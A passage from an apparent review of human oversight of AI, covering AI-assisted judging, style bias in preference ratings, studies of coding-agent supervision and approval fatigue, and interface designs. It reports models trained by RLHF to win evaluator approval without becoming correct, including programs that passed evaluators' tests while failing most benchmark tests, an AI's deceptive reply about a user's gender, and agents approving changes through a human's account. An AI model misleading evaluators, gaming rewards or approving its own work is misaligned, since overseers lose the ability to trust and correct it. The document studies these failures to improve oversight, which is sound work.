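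Shi and colleagues tested other forms of help on a much larger scale, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Other items were about facts or reasoning. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

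One form of help used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that people wouldn't just pick the one with the highest confidence. The other used Gemini 3 Flash to split the task into smaller questions and answer those where its confidence was high, leaving the rest to the person.

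Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But the items people got right changed a lot.

| Form of help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with help | Change when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

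Groups with help corrected about a fifth of the AI's errors, compared with more than a third for groups without help. This correction rate matters more than the overall average for an overseer whose job is to catch errors.

The list often included the right answer. When the model's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception task and 16% of the time in the task about users' preferences, which is worse than picking at random. The difficulty of the items doesn't explain a result so far below chance, although people without help were also wrong on most of the items the AI got wrong. The model had written the reasons for all the answers and tended to make a better case for its top answer.

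In one conversation, an AI told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male, and then said that it had no information about the user's gender. All three judges who worked without help recognised this as deceptive. The list included that interpretation but presented the other interpretation more persuasively. Two of the three judges who saw the list decided that the AI had been truthful. Shi and colleagues chose this case from those with the largest effects, so it is not typical.

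People had little to do on the smaller questions. In a task about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of them. People sometimes spent much longer on a task when they had help, but the tasks where they slowed down most weren't consistently the ones where accuracy improved.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also classified items by whether the model's answer was wrong when it worked alone, but people did not always see that answer as advice. In the preference task, people did not see the earlier conversation that the original user had seen, so some of their "mistakes" may have been reasonable. Still, the fall in corrections is large, appears with both forms of help, and resembles the over-reliance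 in Google DeepMind's randomised fact-checking experiment.

### What the experimenters recorded

Few of these studies published much more than accuracy, confidence and time. Shi and colleagues recorded how long people spent on each item but not on each part of it, and asked for their confidence only at the end. Rahman and colleagues measured beliefs only before and after a three-round debate, so a change could have come from any round.

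Michael and colleagues have the best record of how judges' beliefs changed, since their judges stated a probability after every round, next to the exact quotations they had just received. But nobody has estimated how strong each quotation was, so we can't tell whether judges changed their beliefs too little. Recchia and colleagues have the best record of what people opened, since their participants recorded their screens while searching, but the main results don't connect the pages people read to the changes in their beliefs.

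The second most common cause of mistakes in the New York debates was that the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. The transcripts don't show whether the judge skipped the argument, misunderstood it or thought it unimportant.

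## What preference ratings reward

A judge's mistake in a debate affects one answer, but mistakes in ratings can also shape how a model behaves after training.

### How ratings train a model

In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, then train the AI to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version, each answer gets a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

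$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The earlier weighting model shows how underweighting sources affects these scores. Suppose tidy formatting doubles the odds that an answer is good, and sources that support its claims multiply those odds by eight. Raters compare an untidy, supported answer with a tidy, unsupported one. Bayesian raters who choose in proportion to the odds (8/2, or 4 to 1) pick the supported answer 80% of the time. If raters give the sources a weight of only 0.3, support multiplies the odds by about 1.9, and they pick the tidy answer slightly more than half the time.

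A reward model that learns from the Bayesian raters adds 2.1 to an answer's score for support and 0.7 for tidiness. One that learns from the other raters adds only 0.6 for support and the same 0.7 for tidiness, so training rewards tidiness slightly more than support. Tidiness is probably also easier to learn.

Even the Bayesian raters reward tidiness, because in this example it is a real sign of quality. Once the AI has learned to format all its answers tidily, good or bad, tidiness no longer indicates quality, but a reward model trained on older comparisons still adds the 0.7.

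The reward model learns only from which answer raters chose, so the effect on training is the same whether they didn't open the sources, misread them or gave them too little weight.

### What voters choose

Much of the public preference data comes from "arenas", websites where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for one. Researchers can estimate the influence of style by adding each pair's differences in length and formatting to the equation above. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this for the best-known arena in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), and the ranking of models changed.

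*SciArena* (2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, which means that one standardised unit of extra length multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.28. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a coefficient of 0.334 for AI models that search the web, which multiplies the odds by about 1.40.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) gives the newest estimates, based on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It controls for which model wrote each answer and for 13 measures of style at once. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% better odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. The same difference in length improved the odds by 8.3%, and in variety of vocabulary by 16.8%.

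Some of these features mattered less when people voted after several questions instead of one.

| One standard deviation more of | Better odds after one question | Better odds after several |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| Headings | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| Length | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 16.2% | 13.7% |

People can see bold text at a glance but have to read to notice varied vocabulary, so the pattern would make sense if they rely less on glances once they have read more. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continued may have had different questions or tastes. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the arena's data, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting.

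Anyone can count citations, but learning whether one supports its claim means opening the page, so citations allow a closer comparison between a simple cue and evidence that takes effort to check. Miroyan and colleagues had an AI check the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported their claims had a preference coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had almost the same, 0.273. This fits Li and Aral's finding that people showed no sign of noticing bad links. Miroyan and colleagues' result is only a correlation, though, and depends on the AI's labels.

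Researchers who rate answers in their own field seem harder to impress. In *SciArena*, where they judge answers to scientific questions, the coefficient for length was only 0.141, and raters clearly preferred citations that supported the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points. These raters may have checked more sources, or known the literature well enough not to need to.

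### Length and formatting can be useful

Voters may be right to prefer longer or better formatted answers. A longer answer can cover more of the question, and headings help people find the part they need.

Some of the data support this. In Compar:IA, extra length improved an answer's odds of being preferred by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones, which may mean that people want more detail only up to a point. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was less than half as large when users wanted to look up a fact. When Hou and colleagues controlled for how much content an answer had that its rival lacked, length had no significant effect. The researchers judging the answers preferred those with more such content.

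Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting their rankings for style did not bring them closer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of capability, as it should have if style only misled voters. The rank correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything they measured. The fall from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be chance. Better models may format their answers better, in which case adjusting for formatting removes some of what makes them better.

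An experiment could settle this by changing an answer's length without changing its quality, but that is hard because cutting an answer usually cuts some of its content. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to reverse which answer in a pair was longer and asked annotators to judge the pair again, but it cautions that the comparison still doesn't separate length bias from substance. In the original pairs, the better answer was the longer one 99.3% of the time, yet annotators chose the better answer only 66.9% of the time. They would have done much better by always picking the longer answer, so they relied too little on a simple cue, although they had no way of knowing how reliable it was.

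### Asking whether an answer is correct

Researchers can set taste aside by asking raters whether an answer is correct instead of which answer they prefer. A rater may reasonably prefer a confident tone, but rating a false answer as correct because it sounds confident is a mistake.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo secretly instructed models that are now long out of date to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Online workers then marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The instructions could also change how many errors the models made, so the researchers marked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and compared the workers' marks with their own.

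The workers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas Hosking and colleagues had found fewer. The researchers' marks are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what they were testing. Still, the workers' only task was to find errors, so the result suggests that a confident tone makes people worse at noticing factual errors, not just more willing to forgive them.

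In another part of the study, one group of workers gave 900 answers an overall score, and a different group marked the errors in each answer. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Part of this difference may come from measurement. Workers agreed closely about which answers were refusals but less closely about which contained factual errors, and unreliable marks make an effect look smaller than it is. The scores also can't show whether the first group missed the factual errors or noticed them and thought them minor.

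*Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities did not significantly improve the crowd's ratings, possibly because the raters had missed the errors.

### Training a model to win approval

These results show that raters can miss errors, but not that models learn to exploit this in training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether they do by having people judge a model's outputs before and after training.

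In the question-answering task, the model read a long story from QuALITY, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes.

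In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, and this reward predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

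Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| | Stories, reward from judged arguments | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

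With the first reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, although the study counted "unsure" as a rejection. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the outputs became more convincing without becoming more correct.

The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for the stories, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

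Training made the model's programs harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written before training failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for outputs that were actually correct, correctness improved and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seems to have caused the problem.

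### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reward models in the story task were never given the story. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in more than 85% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. Training could therefore do little to make its answers more accurate and mostly could only make them more persuasive.

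A rerun of the version with the Chatbot Arena reward used a newer model, new prompts and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the stories cut again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result. The rerun didn't use human evaluators, so it did not test whether people still accepted more wrong answers.

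The story experiment is best read as an extreme case. Its reward model never received the story and so gave it no weight, while most raters give some weight to evidence that takes effort to interpret. Wen and colleagues said that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That fairly describes a rater who has three minutes for a long story.

This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the reward there came from running the code. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in this task too, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun it. The programming result also had only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant.

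Nobody seems to have repeated the human part of the study with a current model, or with evaluators who had more time. Evaluators may do better with help from an AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes work by McAleese and colleagues (2024), whose raters caught more bugs when they saw an AI's critiques of the code. However, Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors.

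### AI raters and automatic checks

Developers can also replace human raters with an AI that compares the answers, or with an automatic check such as running a program's tests. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that AI feedback can match human feedback for training models to summarise text and hold conversations, at much lower cost, but that it has many of the same problems.

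*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a model, uses no new human ratings. It trains first on tasks with checkable outcomes and uses a learned reward model only in the last stage, so that the AI has less time to exploit the reward model's flaws. The last stage also penalises length, because answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. Human raters are evidently not the only cause of long answers, though one recipe doesn't show how far the largest companies have gone in replacing them.

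AI raters often share people's biases and sometimes have stronger ones. Hou and colleagues gave the researchers' comparisons to four AI judges, which could not open the cited sources. Two of them strongly favoured longer answers, although the researchers had shown no significant preference for length. An instruction meant to counter this bias left at least 97% of each judge's decisions unchanged. The judge trained specifically to rate answers showed almost no preference for length.

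*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected an older AI rater by predicting which answer it would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the rater's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The people voting in Chatbot Arena also favour longer answers, so the AI rater had apparently favoured them even more.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. *From Lists to Emojis* found that models trained on preferences favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to create a significant bias. Bias in only a few ratings could therefore influence the trained model.

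*Style Over Substance* found that scoring each quality separately significantly improved the AI's ratings, especially on factual accuracy, but did not help human raters.

Automatic checks don't reward bold text, but they can be as narrow as a hurried rater's judgment, as the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task were. Thorough tests make a better reward but take work to write.

### Tasks without an answer key

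For some tasks, nobody can write such tests. Bowkis and colleagues focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is hard to define precisely, but people do it reliably. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system is much harder to supervise.

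On such tasks, they argue, human approval shows only that the output convinced the reviewers, not that it is correct. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could count the wrong answers that people accepted. Without a key, developers would see approval rise but could not directly tell whether the work had improved.

Science has often recovered from errors of judgement because later experiments exposed them. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and the field abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety research can't rely on this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

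Their argument does not show how common such errors will be, and they accept that better training for judges and better review tools would improve human judgement, though probably not enough. They say developers could also train AI on easier tasks and rely on its abilities carrying over to harder ones, or use scalable oversight. To test these methods, they suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, so that the experts' judgements can serve as the answer key.

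## What people do when they supervise AI agents at work

People who supervise AI agents at work rarely have a correct answer to check the agent's work against. They accept a change or a report and may never learn if it was wrong. Interviews can show what supervisors habitually do and why, usage logs can show how often they approve an agent's requests, and a case report can follow one approval from start to finish. None of these can show whether a habit is a mistake, because that depends on how many accepted outputs were bad and how much damage they did.

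### Shortcuts that experienced developers describe

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative.

The developers did most of their checking after the agent had done the work, and they relied on four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had done what its plan described and that code was right if it passed the tests. They skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Someone who saw a log of what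 this developer read would probably think the review was careful, but the developer also admitted to not being able to judge Go code.

Trusting the plan would have failed in the cattrs case, where the code didn't match what the agent had written in it. However, before the agent started, the developers also set limits on what it could touch, reviewed its plans, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. They therefore did some of their checking when there was less to read and mistakes were easier to fix.

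People supervising agents also checked some work much more closely than other work. One person approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Agents produce more than anyone can read, so developers *satisfice*, meaning they stop checking once the result seems good enough. One researcher initially saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways of coping, and they settled the disagreement by going back to the reasons participants had given. Those reasons are good evidence that the developers weren't lazy, but they can't establish that the shortcuts work. A developer can have a sensible reason for not reading the code and still be wrong about how much the tests cover. The developers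 also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and skimming is probably riskier for work that runs for hours.

### Scrutiny that depends on stakes and time

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, described skimming summaries, approving commands without examining them, and telling the agent to fix whatever had failed without asking why it had failed. One scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

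The interviewees said they checked more when a task was important and less when they were in a hurry, as expected under rational inattention. Some knew they were checking less, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. But another said that when they were very busy they might not notice they had stopped checking, and a third noticed only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People who don't notice that they have stopped checking can't have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. The interviewers had asked for examples of accepting output without careful evaluation, so the answers are weak evidence of how often this happens.

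Dissanayake and colleagues studied such lapses directly by having 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

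Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. The researchers traced what had happened in the other 43 cases.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that involved the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't successfully fix it | 4 |

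In the first 34 cases, the participant never produced evidence that would have exposed the fault. But the code was available to read, and the researchers could classify only visible actions, so some participants may have read the faulty line and misunderstood it. The last four cases are the clearest candidates for underweighting, but those participants may have tried to fix the fault and failed.

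Participants mostly didn't realise that their checks had missed faults. In about four fifths of the cases where a fault remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing their results halfway through, they fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. They did some extra checking in 92% of cases in the first half and 91% in the second, so the improvement came from better checks, not more frequent ones. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but participants also learned promptly what they had missed, which people at work often don't.

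### Approvals at a fintech startup

In a real company, it can be hard to tell whether a person checked a change at all. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes 12 weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji leads its three-person engineering team and directed many coding agents at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account.

From 3 October 2026, the main version of the software accepted a change only if an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 changes in the next two weeks met this rule. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which, so 71 is not a count of unreviewed changes. Agents may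 also have submitted some of the reviews behind the earlier estimate of how many public pull requests people had reviewed, which casts some doubt on that estimate.

The other two engineers answered questions about how they review. One has agents and automatic checks read the code line by line, run the tests and confirm that a change is still the same as when it was last approved. This engineer personally decides whether to block a change, chooses the follow-up work and settles the final wording of each review. The other checks the tests that the agent wrote and looks for needless complexity.

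Both engineers said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff (the list of lines added and removed). The first engineer ran one test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the company's automatic run. The second gave boundary values as an example. They found review added little when they only read the diff or confirmed what the automatic checks had already shown.

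Professional fact-checkers similarly tended to leave a website to find out whether to trust it. If the two engineers are right, close reading of a diff can deserve little weight, however much effort it takes, when agents and tests have already checked the same things. But these are the views of two people interviewed by their manager. An engineer who checks only what an agent has found may also miss what the agent missed.

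Approval records can also omit a reviewer's doubts. The first engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a figure that could otherwise be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Someone who saw only the records might conclude that the engineer had missed the problem or thought it unimportant.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

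Companies that sell agents can count approvals across large numbers of users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The company was also promoting its own product, an automatic check that replaces most of these requests.

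A high approval rate alone doesn't prove neglect, because most requests may be fine. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests, only half a percentage point less than someone who approved everything without reading it.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. A plan usually takes longer to read than a single command, so users evidently don't automatically approve whatever takes more reading. However, plans may need correcting more often than commands, and asking for changes to a plan is a normal part of working with an agent.

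To find out how people handle harmful requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, but testers who clicked without reading may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

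The commands were clearly dangerous, so few of these misses probably happened because the commands were hard to interpret. Most of the testers may not have read the command, or may not have cared, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

Even for real users, reading every command isn't always worthwhile. Suppose reading a command takes five seconds, and one command in 10,000 would destroy ten hours of the user's work. Reading would then save an average of 3.6 seconds per command, less than the time it takes. If the dangerous command would destroy 100 hours of work, reading would save an average of 36 seconds per command. Approving commands without reading them could therefore be a serious mistake or no mistake at all, depending on what the user's agent can access.

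People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

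The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence that experienced users monitor their agents closely. An agent that keeps stopping for approval gives people less reason to interrupt it. Claude, the company's own model, classified 32% of interruptions as attempts to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

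### What an overseer can do at each decision

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users are not mainly to blame for poor oversight, because approving an agent's actions properly demands more than people can realistically do. Users have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is safe. The information they need is spread across plans, tool calls and messages between components, and some of it changes or disappears during the run. Users may be unable to find out even something as simple as why the agent chose a particular tool. Rules on oversight list what overseers must be able to do, but barely address whether anyone can do it at every decision.

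Some decisive evidence is also missing rather than neglected, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one recent model could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models.

Mitchell and colleagues also think that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay on the "irony of automation", in which she observed that operators who hand over routine work get less practice at the skills they need when the machine fails. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-rated advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience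 with AI agents was not associated with better results. These findings support the claim that overseers need to know the work, but they don't show that using agents makes people lose that knowledge.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people a document to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The usage data show that people do adapt, by approving fewer individual steps and interrupting more, but nobody has shown that they catch more harmful actions as a result.

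Mitchell and colleagues want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, and to plant known errors to test whether overseers still catch them. Anthropic also wants to interrupt people less, but it hands most of the decisions to an automatic check. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends manual review of an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems, where a few minutes of reading are more likely to be worth the effort.

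## Which ways of presenting evidence get it used

Several remedies are based on the idea that reviewers who skip evidence at work might use more of it if it were easier to interpret. Others withhold the AI's verdict, point reviewers to the part that matters, pay them for accuracy, or divide the reading among several people. These remedies address different failures, so one that gets people to open a trace may not help someone who misreads it.

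### Easier comparisons for shoppers

Supermarket shoppers face the same problem. To find the cheapest cereal among boxes of different sizes, they have to do arithmetic unless the shop gives a unit price, such as the price per 100 grams. In *The Value of Unit Price Information* (1977), J. Edward Russo reports that customers spent 1% less when a supermarket posted unit prices on separate shelf tags, and 3% less when it also displayed them in an organised list.

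The list contained no new prices, but shoppers no longer had to remember one tag while looking for the next. Some of them had apparently not used useful information because comparing it took effort. But a list is also easier to notice than a row of tags. Miyazaki, Sprott and Manning (2000), in *Unit prices on retail shelf labels*, found that making unit prices more prominent increased awareness and use of them among shoppers who normally paid little attention to prices.

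Shoppers can also read information without acting on it. Russo, Staelin and colleagues (1986), in *Nutrition Information in the Supermarket*, found that posted lists of vitamins and minerals improved shoppers' knowledge of nutrition but didn't change what they bought. A list of added sugar did change purchases, and low-sugar breakfast cereals gained market share from sugary ones. The vitamin result looks like underweighting, but shoppers may not have cared much about vitamins. Similarly, a shorter trace won't help if reviewers think traces are irrelevant.

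People's reports of their habits are a poor guide to what evidence they use. The Conversation's *Unit pricing is smart shopping practice but do consumers care* describes a study in which 19% of people said they always used unit prices and another 32% said they often did. But in a simulated shop, people who saw unit prices chose much the same brands as people who didn't.

### The same path, drawn or written out

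*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) came closer to varying only the effort needed to interpret the evidence. Online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out in words ("left, left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

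In the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the highlighted path. In small mazes the highlighted path made no difference, presumably because people could easily find the exit themselves. The written path led to more over-reliance than the highlighted one in medium and large mazes, and in an exploratory comparison it was no better than no path.

Participants evidently used the evidence more when it took less work to follow. The experiment doesn't show whether participants given written directions skipped them or lost their place in the maze.

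In a small follow-up that bears on the third, 15 people saw the highlighted path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. People don't seem to underweight evidence that is both obvious and decisive. But a path through a wall proves the suggestion wrong, whereas a fault in the trace of the worked example still left a 26% chance that the change was good. An interface can also colour a mistake blue only if something has already detected it.

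For documents, the nearest equivalent to the highlighted path is a marked passage in the original text. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured drop in quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting did not improve the students' work, whereas the quotations in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment made unpractised raters more accurate.

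### Reorganising an agent's trace

An agent's trace is harder to mark up than a legal complaint because the problem may be something the agent failed to do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

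In the first study, participants ran the agent with its ordinary trace of actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Because that participant understood the warning sign, this is one of the few recorded cases that could be underweighting. With nothing at stake, trusting the agent may also have been a sensible way to save effort.

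The second study tried three ways of condensing the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with clickable citations, and a "specification" that listed the requirements a right answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

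Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. An outline of sensible steps can therefore act as a simple cue to trust the answer, because it doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step properly. The specification partly avoided this problem, but participants took longer with it and went back to the original trace more often.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, with about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published averages.

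| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants' overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% without it, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't regard as a meaningful improvement. The whole difference came from participants judging right answers more accurately. They caught errors somewhat faster but caught no more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The study had so few participants that the interface could still have raised or lowered accuracy, and the time saving could be chance.

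The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The interface made evidence easier to find, which addresses the first failure, but it also added a new set of the agent's judgments about its own work.

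### Holding back the verdict

If a verdict discourages people from looking at the evidence, making them look at it first might help. Designers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. They interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by making people wait for it or commit to their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and to medicine, where a doctor might have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

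Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea with AI advice in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing functions made people accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff who can choose their own tools may not keep the effective ones.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

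Asking people for a judgement first mainly helps when they would otherwise leave the evidence unopened. It does little for someone who opens a trace and can't follow it. It could also make people stick with a poor first answer, which would be a problem for the radiologists and fact-checkers who already gave AI predictions too little weight.

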